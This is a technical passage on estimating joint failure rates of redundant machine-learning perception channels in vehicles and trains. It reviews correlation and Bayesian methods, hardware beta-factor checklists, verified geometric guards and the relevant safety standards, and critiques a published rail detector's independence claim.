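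Berk and colleagues applied their approach to a hypothetical group of three identical sensors with majority voting. They asked how many hours of error-free driving a sensor would need to show that the group makes at most one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. If the sensors are independent, 40 hours would be enough. A correlation of 0.0001 raises this to 5,900 hours, and complete dependence raises it to 19.2 million hours, the same as for a single sensor. Berk and colleagues conclude that the difficulty becomes showing that the correlation is low, which will probably take more testing than the sensors themselves need.

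The model assumes that all sensors have the same error rate and that every pair has the same correlation. A camera, a lidar and a radar violate the second assumption because fog affects the camera and lidar much more than the radar. The model also cannot represent a fault that always defeats two particular channels but never the third. Berk and colleagues note that majority voting is also a simplification, since real fusion software combines sensor data in more complex ways.

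### Bayesian inference for two channels

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which represents the analyst's beliefs about the miss rates before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior can include evidence that test counts do not contain, such as the provenance records. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, apply this method to a pair in which either channel can trigger the safety action.

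The three unknowns are P_A and P_B, the channels' miss rates, and P_AB, their joint miss rate. If both channels miss r₁ of n demands, only A misses r₂ and only B misses r₃, the likelihood is proportional to

$$P_{AB}^{\,r_1}\,(P_A-P_{AB})^{r_2}\,(P_B-P_{AB})^{r_3}\,(1-P_A-P_B+P_{AB})^{\,n-r_1-r_2-r_3}.$$

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the updated distribution. The prior can strongly affect the result when there are no joint misses or only one, but it would have little effect with 300.

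In one example, Littlewood and colleagues treat the channels' miss rates as known from long experience, at 1,000 per million demands for A and 500 for B. Their prior makes every joint miss rate from 0 to 500 per million equally likely. In a test of 10,000 demands, A misses ten and B misses five. The table compares an analysis that uses only the number of joint misses with one that also uses the separate misses. Each limit is the value that the joint miss rate falls below with 95% probability.

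| Joint misses in the test | Median, joint misses only | 95% limit, joint misses only | Median, all misses | 95% limit, all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 286 | 50 | 180 |
| 1 | 155 | 396 | 120 | 271 |
| 3 | 300 | 465 | 283 | 413 |
| 5 | 375 | 480 | 440 | 485 |

*All rates are per million demands.*

If A detected every pedestrian that B missed, accounting for the separate misses lowers the limit from 286 to 180. If A shared all five of B's misses, accounting for the separate misses raises the median, and an analyst who ignored them would be too optimistic. A result with no joint misses makes strong dependence less likely but does not demonstrate independence, because independent channels would share only about 0.005 misses in such a test.

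The choice of prior can undo these gains. Analysts often choose a Dirichlet distribution because it makes the calculation easy, but Littlewood and colleagues prove that with this prior, the separate misses have no effect on the estimated joint miss rate.

Fixing the channels' miss rates, P_A and P_B, also causes a problem when neither channel misses anything in the 10,000 demands. The median joint miss rate then rises from 250 per million before the test to 420 after it, because only greater overlap between the channels' misses can make such a result more likely. In practice, a test without any misses would be so improbable at those rates that the analyst should question the rates instead of inferring more overlap.

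Littlewood and colleagues also tried replacing the full prior with upper limits for the channels' miss rates. In one test with a single joint miss, this gave a 95% limit of 2,750 per million, compared with 760 from the full prior. The shortcut was conservative in the typical cases they examined, but they could not guarantee that it always would be. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* instead derives a pessimistic prior for such a pair and updates it after demands without a system failure. Popov, in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, considers the heavy computation a lesser obstacle than the prior, which must describe many counterintuitive dependencies between components' failure probabilities.

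Even a prior meant to express ignorance can reduce the amount of testing required. Berk and colleagues' figure of 19.2 million hours assumes Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that gives extra weight to very low error rates. With a flat prior, the same claim would require 30 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior when no earlier evidence exists and conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing.

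### Sampling hard cases and reweighting the results

A test that copies ordinary use spends most of its time on easy demands. In Berk and colleagues' example, snow makes up 5% of driving, so a representative test of 19.2 million hours includes only 960,000 hours in snow. A team can instead oversample the hard cases and correct for this afterwards. For each group of demands g, let π_g be its share in real use, n_g the number of demands tested and r_g the number of joint misses. The estimated joint miss rate is

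$$\hat q = \sum_g \pi_g\,\frac{r_g}{n_g}.$$

Suppose hard encounters, such as people partly hidden in poor light, make up 1% of demands. A team tests 10,000 hard and 10,000 ordinary encounters, and both channels fail together on 2,900 of the hard ones and one of the ordinary ones. Weighting each rate by how often that kind of encounter occurs gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 × 0.29 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.3%, the same as in the opening example. The standard error is about 0.011 percentage points, compared with 0.017 for 100,000 demands sampled at their natural frequency, so this test is more precise with one-fifth as many demands. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 14.5%.

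To calculate ρ or β, the analyst should reweight all four counts in the two-by-two table before applying the formulas. Averaging the two groups' correlations would leave out the dependence that arises because both channels do worse on hard encounters.

The correction is accurate only if the assumed shares are accurate. If hard encounters actually make up 2% of use, the true joint miss rate is almost twice the estimate.

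Oversampling hard cases does little to support a claim that joint misses are very rare. If the team tested 10,000 ordinary encounters and the channels never both missed the same one, the upper limit on the joint miss rate for ordinary encounters would still be 3 in 10,000. Because ordinary encounters make up 99% of use, the limit for the whole system could not be much lower, however many hard cases the team tested. A claim of one joint miss in a million encounters would still need about 3 million ordinary encounters, or a separate argument that the channels cannot both miss the same ordinary encounter.

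Betschinske and colleagues discuss the same correction for test drives on deliberately difficult routes. They found no published work that used it to justify a specific reduction in test distance. Nobody has shown how to calculate what share of real driving such a route represents, because a route has so many relevant properties, including road shape, traffic and weather.

To reduce labelling, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the reliability of redundant sensors without knowing which objects were really there. Their paper, *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, uses object data from Waymo's driving dataset. Some estimates were close, but they changed with the method's settings. Joint misses are especially hard to estimate this way, because the sensors don't disagree about an object they all miss.

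### Why a benchmark value cannot be carried to reliable channels

Researchers usually measure correlation on benchmarks where networks fail often, whereas safety channels should fail rarely. The correlation can be very different at these two failure rates. Suppose 1 demand in 1,000 is hard, and each channel has a 90% chance of missing it. All other demands are equally easy, and the channels miss independently within each group. The table shows what happens as better training reduces misses on the easy demands but not on the hard ones.

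| Easy demands missed | Each channel misses | Both miss, per 100,000 | If independent | c | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 1,080 | 1,016 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 91 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 81 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 81 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

At first the channels look almost independent because their many easy misses hide the shared weakness. A chi-squared test on 50,000 demands would usually fail to detect their correlation of 0.007. If a team applied that value to the final channels, it would predict 0.8 joint misses per 100,000 demands, about a hundredth of the actual number.

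Correlation can also fall as channels improve, if developers correct the shared hard cases first. Whether it rises or falls depends on which misses the new training removes, so no general formula can derive the correlation for a more reliable pair from a benchmark correlation.

The mix of test cases has as large an effect as weather. The correlation between the two channels in the second row would be 0 on a test with no hard demands and 0.80 on a test with 10% hard demands, even though the networks are the same.

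Teams can check for a shared weakness during development by recording the joint miss rate at several stages of training. In the table, each channel's miss rate falls by nearly half between the last two rows, but the joint miss rate stays at 81 per 100,000. When the joint rate stops falling while the channels' own rates continue to fall, more training of the same kind will probably not remove the remaining joint misses, so the team should examine them one by one.

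## Whether hardware separation and diversity scores apply to learned channels

Few hardware projects run the millions of test demands that measuring beta can require, so engineers usually estimate it from a scored checklist. Such a checklist can give two networks trained on the same data a beta of a few per cent even if they share most of their errors, because hardly any of the points depend on the training data.

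### How a checklist produces a beta

The best-known checklist is in part 6 of IEC 61508. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes it as 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including separation, diversity, procedures, training and environmental testing. Engineers answer the questions for their design and add up the points for the defences it has.

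In the 2010 edition, a question can carry an X value, which counts for more when the system tests itself often, and a Y value, which does not. The totals give one score, S, for failures that self-tests miss and another, S_D, for failures that they detect:

$$S = \sum X + \sum Y, \qquad S_D = (Z+1)\sum X + \sum Y.$$

Z ranges from 0 to 2 and is highest for frequent tests that detect nearly all faults. Either score then converts into a beta for a 1oo2 system.

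| Score | Beta for logic | Beta for sensors and final elements, such as valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

A pair of sensors that earns 30 X points and 35 Y points scores 65 for undetected failures, so beta is 5%. If Z is 1, the score for detected failures is 95 and their beta is 2%. A worked example in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses a beta of 10% for pressure transmitters and valves, and 1% to 2% for logic.

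The lower beta for detected failures is based on the assumption that a shared cause often affects the channels at different times, so a self-test can detect the first failure before the second occurs. Channels that share a learned error fail at the same time, and a hardware self-test would not detect the error anyway. An analyst should therefore set Z to zero for learned errors.

The 2010 edition is still the published one. According to IEC (2026), voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds ways to estimate beta for redundant devices on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors, but none of the listed changes concerns trained models. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated for voting limits the method to hardware-related common causes.

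### How well the scores hold for hardware

Field records suggest that the range of betas is too low even for the equipment it was meant for. Hauge and colleagues proposed betas of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, but the worst checklist score would give them only 10%. The raw share of dangerous undetected failures that came from common-cause events was higher still, from 22% for pressure safety valves (32 of 148) to 52% for fire dampers (23 of 44).

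The study compared its betas with handbook values instead of scoring the six installations, so it does not test the checklist directly. The averages also hide large differences between installations. Some had no common-cause events for certain equipment, while others had far more than their share.

Govardhan Rao, writing about railways, complains instead that the IEC method often gives conservative estimates, which lead companies to add unnecessary safety features. The two industries may differ, but the higher betas are stronger evidence because they come from field records.

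The railway thesis also compared the standard's defences with the causes of past safety events. Most common-cause failures came from operation, whereas the standard mainly emphasises design. A well-designed pair of channels can therefore score highly and still fail together because of how people maintain it, as when water from one rinse froze two of an A320's sensors. Learned channels can also fail together because of operational errors, such as sending both channels a faulty update or a wrong camera calibration on the same day.

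### Which questions carry over

The questions in the next table come from the checklist of Govardhan Rao and colleagues, which adds 33 questions to the standard's 37. The last column is a judgement based on how learned errors arise.

| Checklist item | Against hardware faults | Against learned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuit boards, cabinets and cables | Works as before | No effect |
| Independent power supplies | Works as before | No effect |
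| Maintenance by different people at different times | Works as before | Helps if it includes model updates |
| Designers who do not communicate | Works as before | Helps only if data and labels are separate too |
| Different manufacturers, "not re-badged" | Works as before | Helps only if the backbones differ |
| Different physical principles for sensing | Works as before | Helps, but leaves shared labels in place |
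| More than five years of successful field use | Works as before | Counts only for the same weights in the same conditions |
| No exchange between channels except for diagnosis or voting | Works as before | Must also cover training |
| No more than 10 inputs or outputs per channel | Works as before | No useful equivalent |

Separate boards, power supplies and maintenance apply directly to learned channels, because a learned channel still runs on a processor that can overheat or lose power. The rule on staggered maintenance also works well for software. Technicians finish work on one channel and let its diagnostic tests run before they touch the other. A team can likewise update one network, count the cases that both it and the old network miss, and only then update the second. Ordinary self-tests between the updates would not be enough, because a network can stop detecting wheelchair users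 without producing an error message.

Other questions must be reinterpreted for learned channels. The standard excludes re-badged devices because a different manufacturer's name on a sensor is little evidence of diversity if another company made it, and the same caution applies to renamed backbones. Field experience also needs a stricter definition. Five years with one type of pressure transmitter is evidence about the next unit produced, but retraining a network can change which pedestrians it misses, even if the product's name and hardware stay the same.

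The ban on exchanging information makes sense for channels in operation, but learned channels can exchange far more during development. If one network generates the bounding boxes used to train the other, or is its teacher in distillation, both can make the same mistakes even if they are not physically connected.

A few items can earn points for diversity without changing the learned errors. Two copies of one network may miss exactly the same pedestrians even if one runs on a graphics processor and the other on a programmable logic chip from a different maker. Using separate people to commission the channels also has little effect if both groups test with the same faulty labels.

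Physical separation can also earn nearly as much as a complete change of technology. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, a different checklist for programmable electronics, has two columns of scores. In the first, putting the channels in separate rooms or buildings earns up to 95 points, and pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100. In the second, separate rooms earn 65 and the change of technology earns 25. These scores may be reasonable for a fire or flood, but separate rooms give no protection against a labelling fault.

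### Scoring two networks trained on one dataset

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, has a simpler table. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, each measure scores all of its points or none, and a design needs at least 65 out of 100 points to pass. Designers can then use the standard's simplified reliability calculations, which assume a beta of 2%.

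Suppose two vendors each supply a pedestrian detector on its own board, and both networks learned from the same labelled dataset. The wiring, electrical protection and environmental tests all meet the requirements, and the engineers are trained and used a failure analysis in the design. They claim no points for well-tried components, because the processors are new.

| Measure | Points available | This pair |
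|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 | 15 |
| Different technology, design, physical principle or manufacturer | 20 | 20 |
| Protection against over-voltage, over-pressure and similar | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 |
| Failure analysis used in the design | 5 | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintainers | 5 | 5 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 25 | 25 |
| Other environmental influences | 10 | 10 |
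| Total | 100 | 95 |

The pair scores 95 points, and the pass mark is 65. Two exact copies of one vendor's detector would lose the 20 points for diversity and still pass with 75. The points for separation, over-voltage protection, electromagnetic compatibility and environmental resistance add up to 65, so a pair could pass even if nobody had considered how the channels were designed.

The IEC checklist cannot give a realistic figure either, whatever the pair scores, because its worst beta is 10%. If each channel misses 1% of pedestrians, the checklist betas and two measured correlations from earlier sections give these joint misses:

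| Basis | Beta or correlation | Both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC, best score for logic | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| ISO 13849-1, pass | 0.02 | 3 |
| IEC, worst score for sensors | 0.10 | 11 |
| Camera and lidar detectors on pedestrians | 0.31 | 32 |
| Two letter classifiers trained on the same data | 0.71 | 71 |

Of the last two rows, the letter classifiers match this pair more closely, because they shared both their training data and their input. Their correlation implies about 24 times as many joint misses as the beta assumed after an ISO pass. Neither row is a prediction for this pair, however, because the networks behind both rows failed far more often than 1% of the time.

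The checklist is still useful for the electronic failures it was designed for. Suppose each channel fails on 1 demand in 100,000 because of its electronics and on 1 in 100 because of what it learned. With a hardware beta of 1%, shared electronic faults defeat both channels on 1 demand in 10 million. If channel B repeats 30% of A's learned misses in testing, learned errors defeat both on 30 demands in 10,000. Applying the 1% to all failures would give only 2 in 10,000. The analyst should therefore estimate shared electronic failures from the checklist and shared learned failures from joint tests of the networks, then add the two estimates.

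### Replacement questions for learned channels

Nuclear guidance comes closer to fitting learned channels. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) divides diversity into seven categories: design, equipment manufacturer, logic-processing equipment, function, life cycle, signal and logic. Its scoring compares a proposed combination of these with reference strategies, such as pairing analogue with digital equipment, and does not produce a beta factor.

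Signal diversity covers differences in the quantities measured, so it suits a camera paired with a radar. Life-cycle diversity covers the people and organisations that develop each system, and an analyst could extend it to the annotators. Logic diversity would have to include the learned weights as well as the algorithm. No category covers training data, which conventional control systems do not have.

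A checklist for learned channels could replace the general questions about diversity with the following.

| Subject | Question | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the training sets come from different drives, regions and seasons? | Disjoint data lowered the error correlation of letter classifiers from 0.71 to about 0.57, with almost no change in joint errors |
| Labels | Did different people label the sets, under different rules and without a common pre-labelling model? | Relabelling of street scenes found many missing boxes, but nobody counted the joint misses that they caused |
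| Backbone | Do the backbones have different weights, pretraining images and teachers? | On medical images, failures correlated at 0.70 to 0.89 with the same or a closely related backbone, and 0.12 to 0.53 otherwise |
| Toolchain | Do the builds use different compilers and kernel libraries? | Pairs of conversion tools changed the same decisions at least 6.8 times as often as chance predicts, but in copies of one network |
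| Sensing physics | Do different conditions blind the sensors? | Misses by camera and lidar detectors correlated at 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.51 beyond 50 metres |

The evidence is strongest for the backbone question, because the researchers compared many pairs on the same tasks. The sensing question also has evidence from real traffic, although the study did not include two detectors with the same sensor for comparison. The evidence for the other three questions is weaker.

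An "unknown" is treated as a "no", so it counts against the channels, as it does in the provenance table. The joint tests need to probe the coupling that each "no" identifies. A "yes" should not lower the estimated joint miss rate until a test of the finished pair supports the reduction.

#### Why the questions have no points yet

The existing points offer no pattern to follow. Govardhan Rao and colleagues complain that IEC 61508 does not explain how it assigned a value to each question, which is why they could not simply add their own. They use another formula instead, in which each defence gets 1, 5 or 10 points, with more points for greater susceptibility:

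$$\beta = \frac{N_{low} + 5N_{medium} + 10N_{high}}{T}\,\beta_{max}.$$

The N values count the defences at each level of susceptibility, and T is the highest possible total. The maximum beta, β_max, is 10% if the company's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor.

An analyst can add defences to this formula, but they all carry equal weight. Suppose a company has the best rating on all ten defences, so that beta is 10/100 × 10%, or 1%. An analyst adds an eleventh defence, independence of the training data, and gives it the worst rating because both networks learned from one dataset. Beta rises only to 20/110 × 10%, or 1.8%, because good ratings for defences such as cabling and staff training almost completely offset the bad rating for the shared dataset.

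Adding up points for defences is wrong for learned errors, whatever the weights, because one remaining coupling can be enough to cause joint failure. For example, separate backbones do not help if both teams' labels left out the same pedestrian. The value of one defence also depends on the others. In the medical study, fine-tuning different backbones on the same images made their results more alike, so a point for separate backbones would be worth less if the teams shared data.

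Researchers could measure such effects by building pairs with every combination of shared and separate data, labels, backbones, toolchains and sensors, which gives 32 kinds of pair. All of them could run on the same recorded encounters if every sensor had recorded them. Estimating a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% would take roughly 100 joint misses, and so about a million independent encounters with reliable labels. The researchers would also have to repeat the training, since two runs with the same settings can produce different pairs. Even then, the resulting points would apply only to similar tasks and to networks of similar reliability.

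### A conventional channel beside the learned one

The most thorough form of diversity is a second channel that does not use machine learning. For example, a detector that treats any solid object ahead as an obstacle is not trained on labels, so it cannot learn from them to ignore a crouching child.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for such a channel in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* because they see no feasible way to validate that two learned channels fail independently. New hard scenes keep appearing as developers collect more data. They accept that diverse networks are generally more reliable than single ones. They also accept that tests can justify modest confidence in the networks' independence, but not the confidence that a safety-critical system needs.

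Bloomfield and Rushby propose a conventionally engineered guard that monitors the learned system and can override it. Nuclear plants use a similar series of defences. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it drifts towards danger, and a shutdown system stops it if both have failed. In a car, a second learned channel could take the middle role. It would make emergency braking rarer, but the safety claim would rest on the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements and assign strong assurance only to the four with such a guard.

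The guard needs to detect objects independently of the learned perception system. Some proposed guards check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe but take their list of objects from that system. If the system misses a pedestrian, the guard will wrongly treat the road as clear, even though its calculation is correct for the list it was given.

#### Why a verified guard escapes the difficulty problem

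Two networks tend to fail together because the same demands are hard for both. A guard that contains no faults never fails within its specification, however hard the demand is for the network. Bloomfield and Rushby refer to earlier work on guards that engineers have verified so thoroughly that they may be perfect. At worst, a guard with a fault fails whenever the learned channel does, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{learned channel fails}) \times P(\text{guard contains a fault}).$$

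If the network misses 1% of pedestrians and the chance that the guard has any fault is 1 in 1,000, the pair misses at most 1 in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because the second describes doubt about the guard as a whole and, unlike a miss rate, does not vary from one pedestrian to the next. The bound applies only to pedestrians that the guard's specification requires it to detect.

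#### What a verified lidar detector can guarantee

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, place a geometric lidar detector beside a learned driving model. The detector groups laser returns into obstacles without classifying them. An earlier analysis proved that it finds an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

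With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a crouching child 0.6 metres tall up to 40 metres away, but a person lying down, 0.3 metres high, only up to 10 metres away. Ignoring delays, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² could stop for the child from about 85 km/h, but for the person lying down from only about 43 km/h. The designers must therefore choose between a low speed and a guarantee that leaves out low obstacles.

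An earlier design, Perception Simplex, brakes to a stop whenever the geometric detector finds a critical obstacle that the learned model missed. It has no lane information, so it can also stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the geometric detector's software use the learned model's lane estimates, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

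Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator, running each one ten times per scenario. They made the learned model ignore a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from a run on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
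| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither protected design completed a route with an obstacle in the car's lane, because the test ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety software could pass the obstacle's position to a planner before overriding it. The planner then completed 29 of 39 routes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the guard may use a learned output if, in the software, neither that output nor the learned obstacle detector feeds into the other, directly or indirectly. They forbid the guard from using outputs that feed the detector, because one fault could then corrupt both.

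This condition does not rule out a common cause. Lane estimates and obstacle detections can satisfy it even if both depend on the same earlier layers, and in the experiment both came from a single end-to-end model. Suppose glare makes that model miss a stopped car and misplace the lane boundary. The geometric detector still finds the car, but its software may assign the car to the next lane and only release the throttle.

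Bansal and colleagues treat simultaneous lane and obstacle faults as outside both designs' guarantees. In their model, the probability that such a double fault leads to system failure is f₁ for Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for the new design, where f₁ is the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner, f₂ is the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ is the probability that a lane fault misleads the guard. If all three are 0.5, the probability of system failure is 50% for Perception Simplex, 62.5% for the new design and 75% without a guard. They argue that wrong lane estimates would endanger the car anyway, much as failed brakes would. That argument is fair for a lane fault alone, but the analyst still has to find out how often the two faults occur together.

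#### Where simple channels stop helping

The geometric guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. It still holds for objects that move away from the car, but not for a child who runs into the road. All the simulator runs took place in daylight and clear weather. Fog or snow that degrades the lidar can make the guard and the learned model fail together, so the two channels still need an analysis of their shared triggers.

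Emergency braking is also a crude response. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an American study sorted accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of them. The American Automobile Association tested existing automatic braking systems and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at intersections. A guard that brakes too readily endangers the traffic behind and forces the learned planner to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger it.

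Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several specialised guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. For example, one could use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and another could use long-range cameras and speed control on motorways. The car would then need to recognise reliably which conditions it is in. Designers can sometimes simplify the task instead. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs no sophisticated perception, and a conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area.

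For a car on public roads, the team has to measure what share of the learned channel's misses the guard covers. Suppose the network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the guard's guarantee covers 98% of all pedestrians. If the guarantee also covered 98% of the pedestrians the network misses, at most 2 would go undetected by both channels. But low, distant and fast-moving people are probably harder than average for the network too. If the guarantee covers only 80% of the network's misses, as many as 20 could go undetected by both.

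## Making and judging an independence claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the system relies on redundant channels, the argument has to include a claim about how often they fail together. Standards differ in the evidence they require for that claim.

### What the automotive standards require

ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A team may split a requirement between redundant elements, so that two elements developed to ASIL B together meet an ASIL D requirement. Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the team must show that the two are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software generally do not qualify, because they contain the same faults.

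The evidence comes from a dependent failure analysis, which is mainly qualitative and covers both common causes and cascading failures. The team looks for couplings such as shared resources, shared inputs and identical components, and shows how its defences deal with each. Splitting a requirement between elements lets the team develop each one less rigorously, but it does not justify multiplying their miss rates.

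ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A network that fails to detect crouching children because nobody labelled them in the training data is working as built, so that kind of hazard falls under ISO 21448. ISO is revising ISO 26262, and the comment period on a working draft of the vocabulary part closed in March 2026.

ISO 21448 comes closer to a numerical argument. According to Betschinske and colleagues, one of its annexes allows separate validation targets for redundant channels if each can perform the function alone and they share no failure modes. The development team must verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in its statistical model. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method ready for use but warn that an overlooked shared failure mode would undermine the result. They also recommend full access to the system's internal design, which a carmaker may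 not have if it buys a finished detector.

### What the AI documents add

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic and hardware errors, and presents architectural measures as examples. Its clause on assurance arguments discusses quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, while *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes those two standards as insufficient for AI. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that nobody has done this for cars that let drivers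 take their eyes off the road. A team with redundant channels would also need a limit on how often those channels fail together.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements on developers. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The text describes three architectures for redundancy: a backup built without AI, a supervisor that keeps outputs within safe limits, and redundant learned models with a voter. According to a note, one of the three is sufficient, which a team could take as permission to rely on a vote among networks. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a more cautious design that combines all three.

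The technical report suggests making systematic failures less likely by using different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and AI technologies. This list fits learned channels better than the hardware checklists do, although it omits pretrained backbones and compilers.

Some of its other advice needs care. It describes independently trained models as unlikely to fail on the same test cases, but Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted this kind of assumption for ordinary programs. It also accepts verification, validation and simulation as support for an argument that redundant networks are free from common-cause failures. Simulation cannot show that joint failures never happen, though it can support an upper limit on their frequency, and only for conditions that the simulator reproduces.

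Firmer rules are being prepared in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on the requirements part began in February 2025, and developers will use it alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. A safety case written in 2026 therefore cannot claim conformity with TS 22440.

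### The rail obstacle detector

Gleirscher and colleagues estimate a failure rate for a driverless freight train whose three modules each combine a learned channel with a conventional one. They multiply the modules' miss probabilities, 0.0016 each, and get 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected obstacles per hour, against a target of 10⁻⁷. They calculate the 0.0016 as 0.04², assuming that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a figure based loosely on published results.

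The paper also gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its inputs imply 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This error does not affect the final result, which is almost 300 times better than the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a detector can already be certified with cameras alone. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, and they propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Whichever standard applies, the number depends on three doubtful inferences.

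#### From independent explanations to independent errors

To test independence, Gleirscher and colleagues propose running both channels on the same images and recording the pixels essential to each decision as a grid of ones and zeros. If a chi-squared test finds no dependence between the two channels' grids, they conclude that the channels' misses are independent. Otherwise, they propose retraining the network on different data or changing its structure.

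Different grids don't show that two channels fail independently, because a grid records only which pixels mattered to its channel, not whether the channel made a mistake. The same pixels can produce a correct detection at noon and a miss at dusk. One channel might rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, and both could still miss someone in dark clothing.

The test could also reject a good pair. Two working detectors will usually both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their grids will change together as the obstacle's position in the image changes.

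Counting misses instead would fix this. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both channels would be expected to miss the same obstacle 16 times in 10,000, which is enough to measure one module's joint miss rate directly. A count of 16 would give a 95% upper limit on that rate of about 24 in 10,000. The pixel explanations could then help engineers find out why both channels missed the same obstacle.

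#### From a passed test to a product of probabilities

Dependent channels can pass even a chi-squared test that compares the misses themselves. With 300 images, the test would fail to detect an error correlation of 0.1 more than half the time. That correlation would raise a module's joint misses from 16 to 54 in 10,000.

The train would still meet its target in that case, provided the three modules failed independently. The proposed test does not check this, because it compares only the channels within a module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume the modules are independent because they use differently trained networks and different image-recognition software.

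At two demands a day, the target allows all three modules to miss the same obstacle on 1.2 demands per million. The limit calculated earlier, that at most about 1 in 1,300 misses can be shared, corresponds to a beta factor between modules of 0.08%. Even the best score on the IEC 61508 checklist gives a higher beta factor, 0.5%.

To repair this step, the team would replace the product with an upper limit that includes shared causes. Testing alone could hardly establish the required limit, because it would take about 2.5 million independent demands without a joint miss, or 3,400 years of operation for one train. Adding radar or lidar, which Gleirscher and colleagues suggest as an extension, could reduce joint misses. The team could still claim only the rate that its evidence supports, and might have to limit the train's speed or routes accordingly.

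#### From bad weather to detected bad weather

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can defeat both cameras. They expect at least one channel to detect this, either because successive images are identical and shapeless or because they contain white noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. Their model includes a check for degraded images, but they leave bad weather out of their independence argument because they expect the channels to detect it.

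Thinner fog could pass both checks. A train travelling at 120 km/h, the highest speed considered, needs about 800 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.7 m/s². If visibility is 500 metres, an obstacle 800 metres away keeps only 0.2% of its contrast, while the track 50 metres ahead keeps 68%. The images still contain clear, changing shapes, but none of the six cameras can see the obstacle in time.

Suppose 1% of demands occur in such fog and the cameras miss every obstacle in it. The train would then stay within its limit only if the weather checks failed on no more than about 1 in 8,000 of those demands.

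A better check would measure visibility at the braking distance, for example by looking for a mapped signal that should already be in view. The train could then slow down until it can stop within the visible distance. The team would also need to measure how often the check fails on demands that the channels miss.

### Multiplying separate results or testing the pair

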